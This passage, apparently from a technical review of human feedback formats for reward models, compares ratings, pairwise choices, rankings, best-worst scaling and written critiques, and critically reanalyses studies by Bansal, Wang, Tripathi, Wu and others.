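The last two rows are nearly equal even though that study has a substantial format effect, with a cross-format to same-format ratio of 0.77. Bansal and colleagues' result is what one would expect from a format effect of about this size, but with a different amount of noise, a smaller or larger effect could also explain it.

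The data from Bansal and colleagues would allow a fairer test. Four people judged every pair in each format, so an analyst could compare two of the people who made pairwise choices with the other two, and then with two of the people who gave ratings. Bansal and colleagues instead redrew the panels of three at random and found that the disagreement rate had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points. Any two panels drawn from the same four people share at least two members, so this is only weak evidence of how much the rate would vary with new raters.

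Bansal and colleagues found an average rating gap of 1.58 points when both formats produced the same winner, compared with 1.28 when they produced opposite winners. They suggest that when responses are close in quality, raters give priority to different aspects of them. Rater noise would also produce this pattern, because a small error is enough to reverse a close pair.

The written explanations collected for 50 prompts are more suggestive. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, with strict rules on length and wording. Both responses broke the rules. The people who rated the responses penalised the second heavily for this, giving it 2 against the first's 4. But two of the three people who compared the responses chose the second, and one of them called the first "kind of boring in comparison". Perhaps someone who sees a single response checks it against the instructions,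 while someone who sees two flawed responses looks for another way to choose between them. The paper's abstract describes a different pattern, in which people rate dense responses higher but favour accuracy when they choose, and a few examples can't establish which pattern is typical.

### The same test with an AI rater

Bansal and colleagues also had GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, judge about 42,000 pairs in both formats. They set its *temperature*, which controls how randomly it picks words, to 0. At that setting, a model gives almost the same answer every time, so rater noise nearly disappears. Using one model in both formats also rules out differences between groups of raters.

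| | Human panels | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| Same verdict expected if the formats were unrelated | 33% | 38% |

The ties are even harder to interpret here. The choice prompt didn't offer the model a tie. Instead, Bansal and colleagues asked about each pair twice, once in each order, and recorded a tie if the answer changed. So in the 47.1% of choices that count as ties, the order decided the answer. Ties in the ratings arose mostly because the model gave so many responses a 5 or a 6.

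The reversals are better evidence. They are only 8.9% of all pairs, but 38% of the pairs for which both formats produced a winner. Each of these choices stayed the same when the order changed, and random word selection can't explain the conflict, so the two prompts must have elicited different preferences.

The prompts, rather than the answer scale, may be the cause. The rating prompt had the model think step by step before giving its score, while the choice prompt allowed only a verdict. The prompts also contained different worked examples. A better comparison would have changed only the final question.

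Newer models disagreed less but still often, with a rate of 50% for GPT-4 compared with 58% for GPT-3.5-Turbo in the same check. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found widespread inconsistency between scores and choices in all the AI judges it tested, especially on its harder questions.

A further experiment by Bansal and colleagues separated the effect of the scale from the effect of seeing two responses at once. Raters saw both responses together but scored each from 1 to 7. When converted to verdicts, these side-by-side ratings disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, almost the same rate as for choices. Switching from separate to joint evaluation may therefore matter more than switching from scores to choices. But without a second round of separate ratings, we can't tell how much of the 58% would have appeared if raters had simply repeated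 the same format.

### Choosing the best of 64 responses

In Bansal and colleagues' study, the strongest evidence for a systematic difference comes from the reward models. The researchers trained a regression reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and a Bradley-Terry one on its choices. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca-7B generated 64 responses, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest, a procedure called *best-of-n* sampling. People then judged the selected responses against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, using ratings in one evaluation and choices in another.

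The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca-7B's win rate, compared with picking one of its responses at random:

| Format of the human evaluation | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Ratings | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Each reward model did better when the evaluation used the format it was trained on, although the difference in the second row was only 0.7 points. An evaluator who used only choices would conclude that choices make much better training data, while one who used only ratings would see hardly any difference.

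Random errors in the evaluation wouldn't consistently favour the matching format, but they could produce this one result, since each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points. Bansal and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in several ways with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the evaluator. With a smaller reward model, the ratings-trained version led by 5.7 points when the evaluation used ratings and trailed by 3.4 when it used choices. In another version, they converted the ratings to choices before training, so that both reward models had the same loss function. The ratings-trained version then led by 4.0 points when evaluated with ratings and trailed by 2.3 when evaluated with choices. The pattern therefore comes at least partly from the judgments themselves, not just from how the reward model learns from them.

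A weakness of these repetitions is that the same AI model supplied the training labels and judged the results, so any quirk it has in one format would help the reward model trained in that format. In the human evaluation, such a quirk would help only if people shared it. If the human result holds up, it points to a shift that people and the AI model share, which the format-by-item term in the measurement model describes. The result doesn't show which format is closer to what users need.

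### Rating first and choosing second

In Wang and colleagues' dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, the same annotators used both formats, which avoids the problem of having different people in each. Annotators saw a prompt with two responses and scored each from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and several other qualities. They then picked the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. After pooling the three to five judgments of each pair, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness scores.

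Carry-over probably accounts for part of this. A rater who has just given A a 4 and B a 3 will find it awkward to choose B a minute later. If the ratings contained a slip, such as overlooking an error in A, the choice is likely to contain it too. Pooling can also raise the correlation by averaging out the part of each person's noise that differs between the formats. The variances from the hypothetical study show both effects:

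| Share of the residual variance carried over | One rater | Average of the same three raters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Half | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| All | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The correlation between formats ranges from 0.50 to 0.90, even though the format effect is the same in every cell. Averaging raises the correlation unless most of the noise carries over from one format to the other, because shared noise already makes the formats agree. Wang and colleagues also pooled only the three most similar judgments of each pair, which removes more noise than ordinary averaging.

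Their design also leaves out one possible source of a format effect. Annotators saw both responses while rating them, so both formats involved joint evaluation. In the pooled data, the second response won 41.6% of the choices and the first won 36.5%. The ratings also favoured the second response, by 39.3% to 33.9%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses. If position was the cause instead, it affected both formats and helped them agree.

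The correlation of 0.90 shows that annotators who rate two responses side by side and then immediately choose between them seldom contradict themselves by much. It does not rule out a large difference between separate ratings and pairwise choices.

### Preferences between equally rated responses

The pooled choice favoured one response in 45.5% of pairs whose pooled helpfulness scores were equal. Wang and colleagues see this as support for their hypothesis that choices can separate responses that a five-point scale cannot. However, the rules for collecting and pooling the choices could have produced many of these preferences.

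Annotators couldn't mark a tie, and the guidelines told them to pick the shorter response if they considered the two otherwise equal. Annotators who followed this rule would agree with each other, and their pooled choice would look like a real preference.

Random answers could also look like agreement. Suppose that nobody has a preference and each annotator picks a response as "slightly better" by tossing a coin. These choices count as 1 or −1, and the pooled preference is the average of the three most similar, rounded to a whole number. With three annotators, it differs from zero only if all three agree:

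| Annotators | Chance of a pooled preference from coin tosses |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 100% |

With five annotators, at least three must pick the same response, so the three most similar judgments are always unanimous. The observed 45.5% lies within this range. If most of the pairs had only three annotators, 45.5% would be well above chance, and real preferences or the rule about shorter answers would have to explain the excess. Asking new annotators to judge the equally rated pairs would show whether they prefer the same responses. Leaving out pairs where the winner is shorter would then help separate real preferences from the effect of the rule.

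### Reward models from matched data

Because the ratings and choices cover the same responses, Wang and colleagues could compare reward models without changing the prompts or the people. They trained each model from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The score is mainly the percentage of pairs in which the reward model ranks the better response higher, averaged over four categories.

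An ordinary Bradley-Terry model uses only the direction of each choice. To use its strength as well, Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss by $m$, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

$$L_{\text{scaled}}=-m\log P(\text{chosen}\succ\text{rejected})$$

A pair with a strong preference then counts as if it appeared three times in the data.

| Training data | Type of reward model | RewardBench score |
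|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | Regression | 93.0 |
| Choices, direction only | Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Choices with strength | Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then choices with strength | Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the model uses all the information in the annotations. The scores support this for their data, since 93.0 and 92.7 are too close to separate on a benchmark of this size. But the scores don't show that a company could replace separate ratings with choices from another group of people, because the two training sets came from the same annotators in the same sitting, and many of the judgments were probably near copies of each other.

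The score of 93.7 is weaker evidence for Wang and colleagues' interpretation that ratings and choices contain complementary information. It is 0.7 points higher than the 93.0 for ratings alone, and that 93.0 fell to 92.7 when they added a second stage that used only the direction of the choices. They could have tested for complementary information by comparing the combined model with one that had a second stage of training on more ratings.

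Their early experiments suggest the opposite. When they turned ratings into choices by subtracting one score from the other, the resulting Bradley-Terry models were disappointing. They suspect that people who score responses individually aren't thinking about how the responses compare. The conversion also turns every pair with equal scores into a tie, which an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can't use.

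### Style changes that sway AI judges

Neither study had an outside criterion to check the human judgments against, so neither could show format bias. Tripathi and colleagues come closer, because some of their tests have a checkable right answer. They call it *distracted evaluation* when a judge is told to assess one quality but responds to something irrelevant, such as a confident tone.

Their main experiment used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, with answers from six language models. An AI judge first compared two answers. The researchers then told another model to rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style without changing the facts or correcting any errors. If the judge preferred the rewritten answer, they counted a flip. They repeated the process with absolute scores from 1 to 7.

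| Change of style | Flips in pairwise choices | Flips in absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordier and more complex | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

The figures are averages over four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, and the gap is large for each. Tripathi and colleagues conclude that scores are more robust and recommend them for tasks such as following instructions.

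Some flips may be reasonable, because a capable model that rewrites a weak answer may make it clearer as well as more confident, even when told to change only the tone. Rewriting the losing answers in a neutral style would show how many flips come from rewording alone. The experiment also does not bear directly on human raters, who may notice that a confident answer is wrong.

### Robust or insensitive?

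A judge that gave every answer a 5 would never flip, but its scores would be useless. The low flip rate for scores could therefore mean that style doesn't affect them or that hardly anything does.

Tripathi and colleagues compared scores with choices using 400 prompts, each containing three formatting instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. When two responses followed all three instructions and differed only in style, judges gave them equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases but called them a tie in only 2% to 7% when asked to choose between them. A tie was the right answer and both formats allowed it, so the choices were biased on this test.

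Next, the researchers compared a response that followed all the instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them. Ratings and pairwise choices both usually identified the better response. When the researchers made the worse response more assertive, choices became much less accurate, especially if it had broken only one or two instructions, but ratings stayed about as accurate as before. A judge that gave everything the same score couldn't have identified the better response, so insensitivity doesn't fully explain why assertiveness affected ratings less.

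But a broken formatting rule is a clear fault, and the scores may still miss subtler differences. In another experiment, Tripathi and colleagues used a Llama judge to rank the six MT-Bench models. They list GPT-4 among the three lowest-ranked models under absolute scoring, which puts it below Alpaca-13B, a far weaker model. If that list is correct, the scores were poor at telling strong models from weak ones on open-ended questions. Assertive rewriting moved the lowest-ranked models up sharply when the ranking used choices and much less when it used scores, but the stability of the scores has little value if the original ranking was wrong.

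Coarse scores can also hide a bias without removing it. Suppose a judge values an assertive tone at 0.2 points and rounds its scores to whole numbers. An answer worth 5.1 gets a 5 with or without the assertive tone, but in a pairwise choice the judge would pick the assertive version every time. For an answer worth 5.4, the assertive tone raises the value to 5.6, which rounds to 6. If the answers' true values are spread evenly between whole numbers, a fifth of the assertive answers gain a full point and the rest gain nothing. The average gain is still 0.2, so a regression reward model trained on enough of these scores would learn the bias.

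The number of flips is therefore a poor measure of bias when one format produces many more ties. A better measure would compare the effect of style with the effect of quality in the same format. If an assertive tone raises the average score by 0.2 and following one more instruction raises it by 1.0, the tone has a fifth of the effect of following another instruction. Researchers could estimate the same ratio for pairwise choices by fitting a Bradley-Terry model with one term for tone and another for the number of instructions followed.

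### Translators who used three formats

In two recent experiments, the same people used both formats at different times. Neither experiment involved chatbot answers, but both avoid some of the problems with the earlier human studies.

For *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge machine translations in three ways. In the first, they saw one translation, marked its errors and classified each by type and severity, and a formula turned the errors into a score. In the second, they did the same with two translations side by side. In the third, they saw two translations and rated which was better on a five-point scale that included a tie. The same three people judged each translation in all three formats.

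| Formats compared | What changes | Agreement on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate and side-by-side error marking | Number of translations in view | 0.635 |
| Side-by-side error marking and choice | Task | 0.628 |
| Separate error marking and choice | Both | 0.554 |

Changing both features lowered agreement more than changing one, as expected from a format effect, but noise could also explain this. For English to German, Krippendorff's alpha between translators was 0.36 for side-by-side error marking, 0.23 for separate error marking and 0.24 for choices. Only the first two rows include side-by-side marking, the most reliable format, so agreement should be lower in the third row even without a format effect. For Chinese to English, noise is a less convincing explanation because the alphas were much closer together, at 0.22 to 0.25. Song and colleagues didn't have translators repeat a format,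 so there is no same-format figure to compare with the agreement between formats.

The experiment reveals one source of noise in separate ratings. When two translations of a Chinese sentence contained the same error, translators who saw them separately marked it in the same place in both only 27% of the time. When they saw the translations side by side, they did so 67.5% of the time. If a translator overlooks the error in one translation but penalises it in the other, the penalty adds a false difference between the two scores.

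Consistency also rose, from 27% to 47%, for translations that never appeared side by side, so seeing the translations together may not account for the whole improvement. Song and colleagues suggest that making comparisons sharpened the translators' standards. But they collected the separate judgments in 2023 and the others in 2024, so practice could also have made the translators more consistent.

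Ties were less common with separate error marking (about 7% of pairs) than with choices (16% to 19%), the opposite of the pattern in Bansal and colleagues' study. A score built from a list of errors can take many values, so exact ties are rare. Ratings therefore don't inherently produce many ties, and a scale with more steps may give quite different results from a 1-to-7 scale.

The formats mostly agreed on which translation system was better overall. For Chinese to English, all three agreed on the winner in all five pairs of systems. For English to German, they differed on one of five pairs, where the pairwise choices slightly favoured the system that both kinds of error marking had ranked lower. Averaging over many sentences removes much of the noise, along with format effects that favour different systems on different sentences. A reward model has to score individual responses, so agreement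 about whole systems is less reassuring for RLHF.

### Experts who rated and compared paintings

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings. The paintings fell into three categories, with five experts for each. The experts first rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After two days' rest, the same people compared 612 pairs of those paintings on each quality and could call a tie. (Zhao and colleagues describe Bansal and colleagues' raters as the same people in both formats, but theirs is the study that actually used this design.)

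To compare the two formats on equal terms, Zhao and colleagues converted each expert's ratings into verdicts on the same 612 pairs:

| Agreement among five experts | Choices | Ratings converted to choices |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| All five gave the same verdict | 42.4% | 28.7% |

The experts agreed more when they made choices than when they gave ratings, even though they could look at reference paintings for each level of the rating scale. They used that scale differently. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of scores at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. The experts also differed in how they made choices. Some never called a tie, and one did so on about a quarter of pairs.

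The extra agreement was expensive. The experts spent about 108 hours on comparisons and 7 on ratings. Two experts' rankings of the paintings had an average correlation of 0.74 when based on choices and 0.62 when based on ratings. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging the ratings of two experts would raise the reliability from 0.62 to

$$\frac{2\times0.62}{1+0.62}=0.77$$

That is more reliable than one expert's comparisons and would take about an eighth of the time. Ratings do better in this calculation partly because each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons. A study with fewer comparisons per item would take less time but produce less stable rankings. The trade-off is likely to be different for AI responses, because raters have to read long answers before rating or comparing them.

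None of these figures shows whether the two formats favour the same paintings. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also had people rate and compare paintings, but it measured agreement between people in the same way and kept only five participants. Zhao and colleagues plan to release the individual judgments from their study, which would let an analyst answer the question by calculating the cross-format to same-format ratio. The order of the tasks would still be a problem, because every expert rated the paintings first and so already knew them when the comparisons began.

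## Rankings, written critiques and question wording

Ratings and pairwise choices are the best-studied formats, but developers also collect rankings and written critiques. A single ranking seems to supply many pairwise choices, and a critique seems to explain a choice. In any format, developers must also decide how to word the question.

### Six pairs from one ranking

If a rater ranks $K=4$ answers about photosynthesis in the order A, C, B, D, the $K(K-1)/2=6$ pairs are A over C, A over B, A over D, C over B, C over D and B over D. A team can then train a Bradley-Terry reward model on these pairs as if the rater had made six separate pairwise choices.

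A ranking of four responses gives six pairwise comparisons, but they aren't independent, because a rater who puts A above C and C above B has also put A above B. Six independent choices could come out in $2^6=64$ ways, but four responses have only 24 possible orders. Nine responses give 36 pairs but only 362,880 possible orders, about as many as the outcomes of 18 or 19 independent two-way choices.

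A ranking also hides some of the rater's noise. A careless rater who judged the pairs separately might choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and this cycle would reveal a mistake. A ranking can't contain a cycle, so the pairs taken from it always look consistent.

One mistake in a ranking can reverse several pairs. Suppose the rater misreads D, the worst answer, and puts it first, giving D, A, C, B. Three of the six pairs are now wrong, even though the other three answers are in the right order. Moving an answer by $m$ places reverses $m$ pairs, whereas a mistake in a separate pairwise choice affects only that pair.

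These clusters make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. Suppose a team collects 100 rankings of four responses, and each has a 10% chance of putting the worst response first. Each such error reverses three of the ranking's six pairs, so on average 30 of the 600 pairs will be wrong, or 5%. If the pairs were independent, the number of wrong pairs would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{600\times0.05\times0.95}=5.3$. Because the errors are clustered, it is $3\sqrt{100\times0.1\times0.9}=9$. For estimating the error rate, the 600 pairs give only about as much information as 211 independent pairs. Rankings may still be efficient, since a rater reads four responses to rank them but would read twelve to judge six pairs separately.

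### A ranking as a series of choices

The *Plackett-Luce model* gives a probability to the whole ranking instead of splitting it. It describes a rater who picks the best response, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and continues until none remain. If the responses are numbered in ranked order,

$$P(1\succ2\succ\dots\succ K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r_j}}$$

Suppose the values of $e^r$ are 4 for A, 3 for C, 2 for B and 1 for D. The rater picks A first with probability 4/10, then C from the remaining three with probability 3/6, then B over D with probability 2/3, so the ranking A, C, B, D has probability 0.13. With two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an overview of the field, notes that the early chat models Starling 7B and 34B used a loss of this kind.

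In theory, splitting the ranking wastes some information but doesn't distort the scores. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that both methods approach the true scores as the data grow, and that the full-ranking method has smaller variance in large samples. Both work because, in the Plackett-Luce model, A finishes above B with probability $4/(4+2)$, exactly as in the Bradley-Terry model. The proof assumes that raters' rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the true score is a linear function of known features of the response.

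Real raters make other kinds of mistakes, and the two methods react to them differently. The table compares the loss for a mistaken ranking with the loss for A, C, B, D, using the same scores:

| Ranking given | Mistake | Rise in Plackett-Luce loss | Rise in loss over six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, A, C, B | Worst response first | 80% | 133% |
| C, B, D, A | Best response last | 102% | 99% |

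In the Plackett-Luce model, putting D first takes one unlikely choice and leaves the rest of the ranking ordinary, whereas putting A last means passing over the best response three times. Splitting either ranking into pairs gives three wrong pairs, which are less likely when D comes first.

Pairs that don't overlap are independent in the Plackett-Luce model. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) points out that a person who ranked five copies of A and five copies of B would therefore supply five independent comparisons of A with B. The paper considers it improbable that a human evaluator would behave this way. In the measurement model from earlier, the rater's taste affects every pair in the ranking, and it averages out only across raters.

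*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) found no clear advantage for training reward models on either full rankings or pairs. An AI model that can interpret images ranked scenes of a simulated robot arm by how close it was to finishing a task, such as opening a drawer. The researchers trained one reward model on the full rankings and another on the pairs, for each of three tasks and for rankings of three, four and five images. Only one of the nine comparisons was significant, with success rates of 26% for full rankings and 7% for pairs ($p=0.045$), and correcting for the number of comparisons raised the p-value to 0.405. Each condition had only five training runs, and some average success rates had standard errors of about 20 points, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

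Katkuri and colleagues also tested plain pairwise choices, with the same number of questions per round. Splitting a ranking of five images yields ten pairs per question instead of one, but the extra pairs did not consistently improve results. Success rates on the three tasks were 89%, 47% and 7% with split rankings, compared with 89%, 39% and 38% with plain choices. The extra pairs may contain little new evidence, but the longer rankings may also have contained more mistakes.

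### Picking only the best and the worst

*Best-worst choice*, usually called best-worst scaling, is a variant that takes less effort because the rater sees several items and picks only the best and the worst. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) gives an example with four items. If A is best and D is worst, the two answers give the order of every pair except B and C, which is five of the six pairs. With $K$ items, they give the order of $2K-3$ pairs, which is 15 of the 36 when $K$ is nine. A simple score for each item is the percentage of times raters picked it as best minus the percentage they picked it as worst.

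*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale. Crowd workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. Each format received about 64,000 annotations, where one annotation was either a rating of one term or a choice of the most and least positive of four terms. The researchers repeatedly split each set of annotations in half at random and correlated the scores from the two halves. The average correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings, and best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many annotations.

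That saving depends on counting annotations. To reach 0.95, each half of the rating data needed 10 ratings per term. Best-worst choice needed three annotations per term, but each showed four terms, so raters read each term 12 times on average. Reading a word takes no time, whereas reading four long chatbot answers could take most of the rater's effort. At full size, raters read each term 40 times per half in the best-worst data. By the Spearman-Brown formula, 40 ratings per term would have a reliability of

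$$\frac{4\times0.95}{1+3\times0.95}=0.99$$

For equal amounts of reading, ratings would therefore do about as well as best-worst choice overall. Best-worst choice kept an advantage on the hardest items. For 83 positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", its reliability was 0.79, compared with 0.17 for ratings. Collecting four times as many ratings would raise their reliability only to 0.45.

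The study also reports how well the two formats agree, so the format effect can be estimated. Across all terms, the full sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.93. Correcting for noise as in the section on splitting disagreement gives a ratio of about 0.95, so the formats measured nearly the same thing. For phrases with a negation, the ratio falls to about 0.81. For the 83 positive ones, the correlation between formats was −0.05, although it should have been about 0.5 if noise were the only cause of disagreement. If the two groups of workers were alike, the formats themselves ordered these phrases differently. The same could happen with chatbot answers whose quality is hard to judge, but testing that would need a separate study.

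### Training on the reasons

A critique could help a reward model by showing which features of a response mattered. Wang and colleagues tested this with the written justifications in HelpSteer2-Preference. They trained a language model to read two responses, write a justification like the annotators' and end with a sentence naming the better response. They then shortened the text that the model had to produce:

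| What the model learned to write | RewardBench score | Chat-Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification and a sentence naming the winner | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| Sentence naming the winner | 88.4 | 78.7 | 85.3 |
| Only "1" or "2" | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |

The bare choice did best overall. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model can learn why one response is better without human explanations, and does so more effectively than by copying them. All three versions scored below the team's best Bradley-Terry model trained only on choices, which scored 92.7.

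The result is weaker evidence against critiques than it first appears. Most of the 1.9-point gap between the first and third versions could come from the form of the verdict, because the second and third versions both give only a verdict and their scores still differ by 1.6 points. Adding the justification to the sentence lowered the overall score by only 0.3 points, and it raised the score on Chat-Hard, which pairs a great answer with a good one, by 3.5 points. Wang and colleagues consider Chat-Hard the closest match to their training data. The justifications may have helped on familiar kinds of prompts but not on mathematics and code.

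Using up to three justifications per pair instead of one raised the overall score from 86.1 to 88.1, so one person's reasons may give too narrow a view of a choice. Wang and colleagues had only about 6,600 training pairs and let annotators write freely. They caution that more data or more structured critiques could change the conclusion.

### Raters who defended the wrong response

A reward model trained on critiques also depends on whether raters' stated reasons are their real ones. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested this with *choice blindness*, a method from psychology in which the experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice and asks them to explain the swapped choice as if it were their own.

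Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs of AI responses. After some choices, they saw a new page with one response labeled as their choice and were asked to justify it. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the response they had rejected. Participants explicitly objected on only 18 of the 200 swapped trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 people did not object to any of their four swaps.

One question asked why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose an answer about the planet Venus, then saw the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer itself a planet. The participant praised it for "specific and accurate information". To see how common this was, Wu had AI models sort all 200 justifications by the response they described, and checked the results by hand:

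| Content of the justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that this was not the chosen response | 18 | 9.0% |
| Describes the response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Describes the rejected response on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to tell, such as "Good response" | 71 | 35.5% |

The 91% therefore overstates how often people adopted the swapped response. In 69 cases, they described the answer they had chosen, either because they remembered it or because they didn't read the new page carefully. The 42 cases in the third row are the clear ones of people defending the rejected response, though some could be accidental matches, since two answers to the same question often share content. Wu also collected justifications on unswapped trials, and sorting those the same way would show how often a genuine reason seems to describe the other response.

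Some participants may have noticed a swap and kept quiet. Nine people who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Others may have assumed they had clicked the wrong button, or cared too little to object. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, so many of their preferences may have been weak.

The 42 cases show that people can write a plausible reason for a choice they didn't make, so a fluent critique is poor evidence that its stated reason caused the choice, or that the rater would choose the same way again. The critique can still be useful as a claim about the response. If it says that an answer gets the date of a battle wrong, anyone can check the date, whatever led the rater to choose the other answer.

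The experiment doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, or give any error rate for them. Participants made their choices before the swap, nobody swaps choices in ordinary data collection, and Wu didn't ask anyone to judge a pair again. The justification page showed only one response. Wu notes that professional platforms often keep both in view, which would make a swap easier to spot. It is also unclear whether reasons written *before* a choice are more trustworthy. They can't be excuses for a choice already made, but writing them might change the choice.

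Wu ran a similar test on fifteen AI models, telling each one that it had preferred the response it had rejected. When their earlier reasoning was still visible, nine models almost never accepted the false claim. When the first answer contained only a choice, four models accepted the claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Some models had apparently been checking the claim against their written reasoning.

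### Changing the question or training the rater

Even in a fixed format, the wording of the question can affect the answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using short routes through a simple video game. In the game, a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. The researchers taught participants these rules, so participants knew the true reward.

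Two sensible standards can give different answers about which route is better. Suppose one route uses two moves to fetch a coin and ends further from the goal, scoring −1, while another uses two moves to head straight for the goal, scoring −2. The first has the higher *partial return*, which is the total score so far. The second has lower *regret*, which measures how far the moves fell short of the best possible play. Most RLHF algorithms assume that people compare partial returns.

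The researchers randomly assigned people to three versions of the question, with nine people in each:

| Question | Intended standard | Effect compared with the neutral question |
|---|---|---|
| Which path do you prefer? | None | – |
| Which path has better immediate outcomes? | Partial return | Small shift towards it ($p<0.05$) |
| Which path reflects better decision-making? | Regret | Smaller shift, not significant |

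Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make them consider how good the vehicle's final position was. The question instead produced a significant shift towards regret.

Training had a stronger effect. Participants who learned to calculate either partial return or regret followed that measure much more closely than a control group did ($p<0.01$ for both). When the researchers moved participants to a different game, the training in partial return still had an effect, but the training in regret did not. The researchers suspect this is because regret was tiring to calculate and people's untrained preferences were already fairly close to it.

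These groups had only nine or ten people each, and the statistical tests treated each person's many judgments as separate evidence, so the p-values are probably too low. Closer agreement with a standard also doesn't guarantee a better reward model. Learning from the raters trained in partial return worked comparatively poorly, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the true reward being hard to identify from such judgments.

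Chatbot answers usually don't involve a series of moves, so these two standards don't transfer directly. But "Which answer is better?" is similarly open to interpretation, since one rater may think of accuracy and another of how pleasant the answer is to read. A more specific question or more training could reduce disagreement by getting everyone to apply the same standard. Higher agreement would then show that the raters understood the instructions, but the company could still have picked the wrong standard.

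### Combining several types of feedback

If each format has its own weaknesses, a reward model might do better by learning from several. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, using ten simulated environments, mostly walking robots and driving. A program with access to the true reward produced six types of feedback, including ratings from 1 to 10, pairwise comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. The researchers added random noise to the feedback and trained a reward model on each type.

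Other types of feedback often matched or beat pairwise comparisons. In the walking tasks, noise reduced the correlation with the true reward more for reward models trained on ratings and comparisons than for those trained on descriptions, which assign a value to a whole group of similar situations. Averaging all six reward models matched the best single type in one walking task but did no better than the average type in another.

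The simulation can't show whether mixing formats would cancel out each format's biases. Metz and colleagues derived the ratings and comparisons from the same true reward and added noise with no preferred direction, so a simulated rater never, for example, liked numbered lists more when comparing than when rating. The researchers acknowledge that real feedback may contain various biases and recommend measuring them in studies with people.

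Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, fitted a separate noise level to each type of feedback. For pairwise choices, this adds one number, $\beta$, to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r_A-r_B)}}$$

At $\beta=0$, the rater chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large, the rater almost always picks the higher-scoring response. Researchers often set $\beta$ to 1 for every type of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues instead estimated it by giving people a known reward and observing how often they acted against it.

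In simple grid games, the fitted $\beta$ usually led to better rewards than the default, especially when the simulated person was very noisy. Assuming too little noise did more harm than assuming too much. If A is better by 0.85 points and $\beta$ is really 1, a rater picks B 30% of the time. With $\beta=5$, the predicted rate is only 1.4%, so an ordinary slip counts as strong evidence that B is better. In a study with seven people, fitting $\beta$ helped with demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons. The researchers had made the demonstrations difficult by making the controls slippery, while people found the comparisons easy.

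For chatbot answers, nobody knows the true reward. In a single format, doubling $\beta$ and halving every score leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so choices alone can't separate the noise level from the size of the scores. But if raters judge the same responses in two formats, the data can show how noisy one format is relative to the other.

### Why a noise level can't describe a format effect

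Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting $\beta$ helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or paid too much attention to extreme rewards, though a method given the exact bias often did much better. Fitting $\beta$ didn't help when they were too optimistic about the outcomes of their actions.

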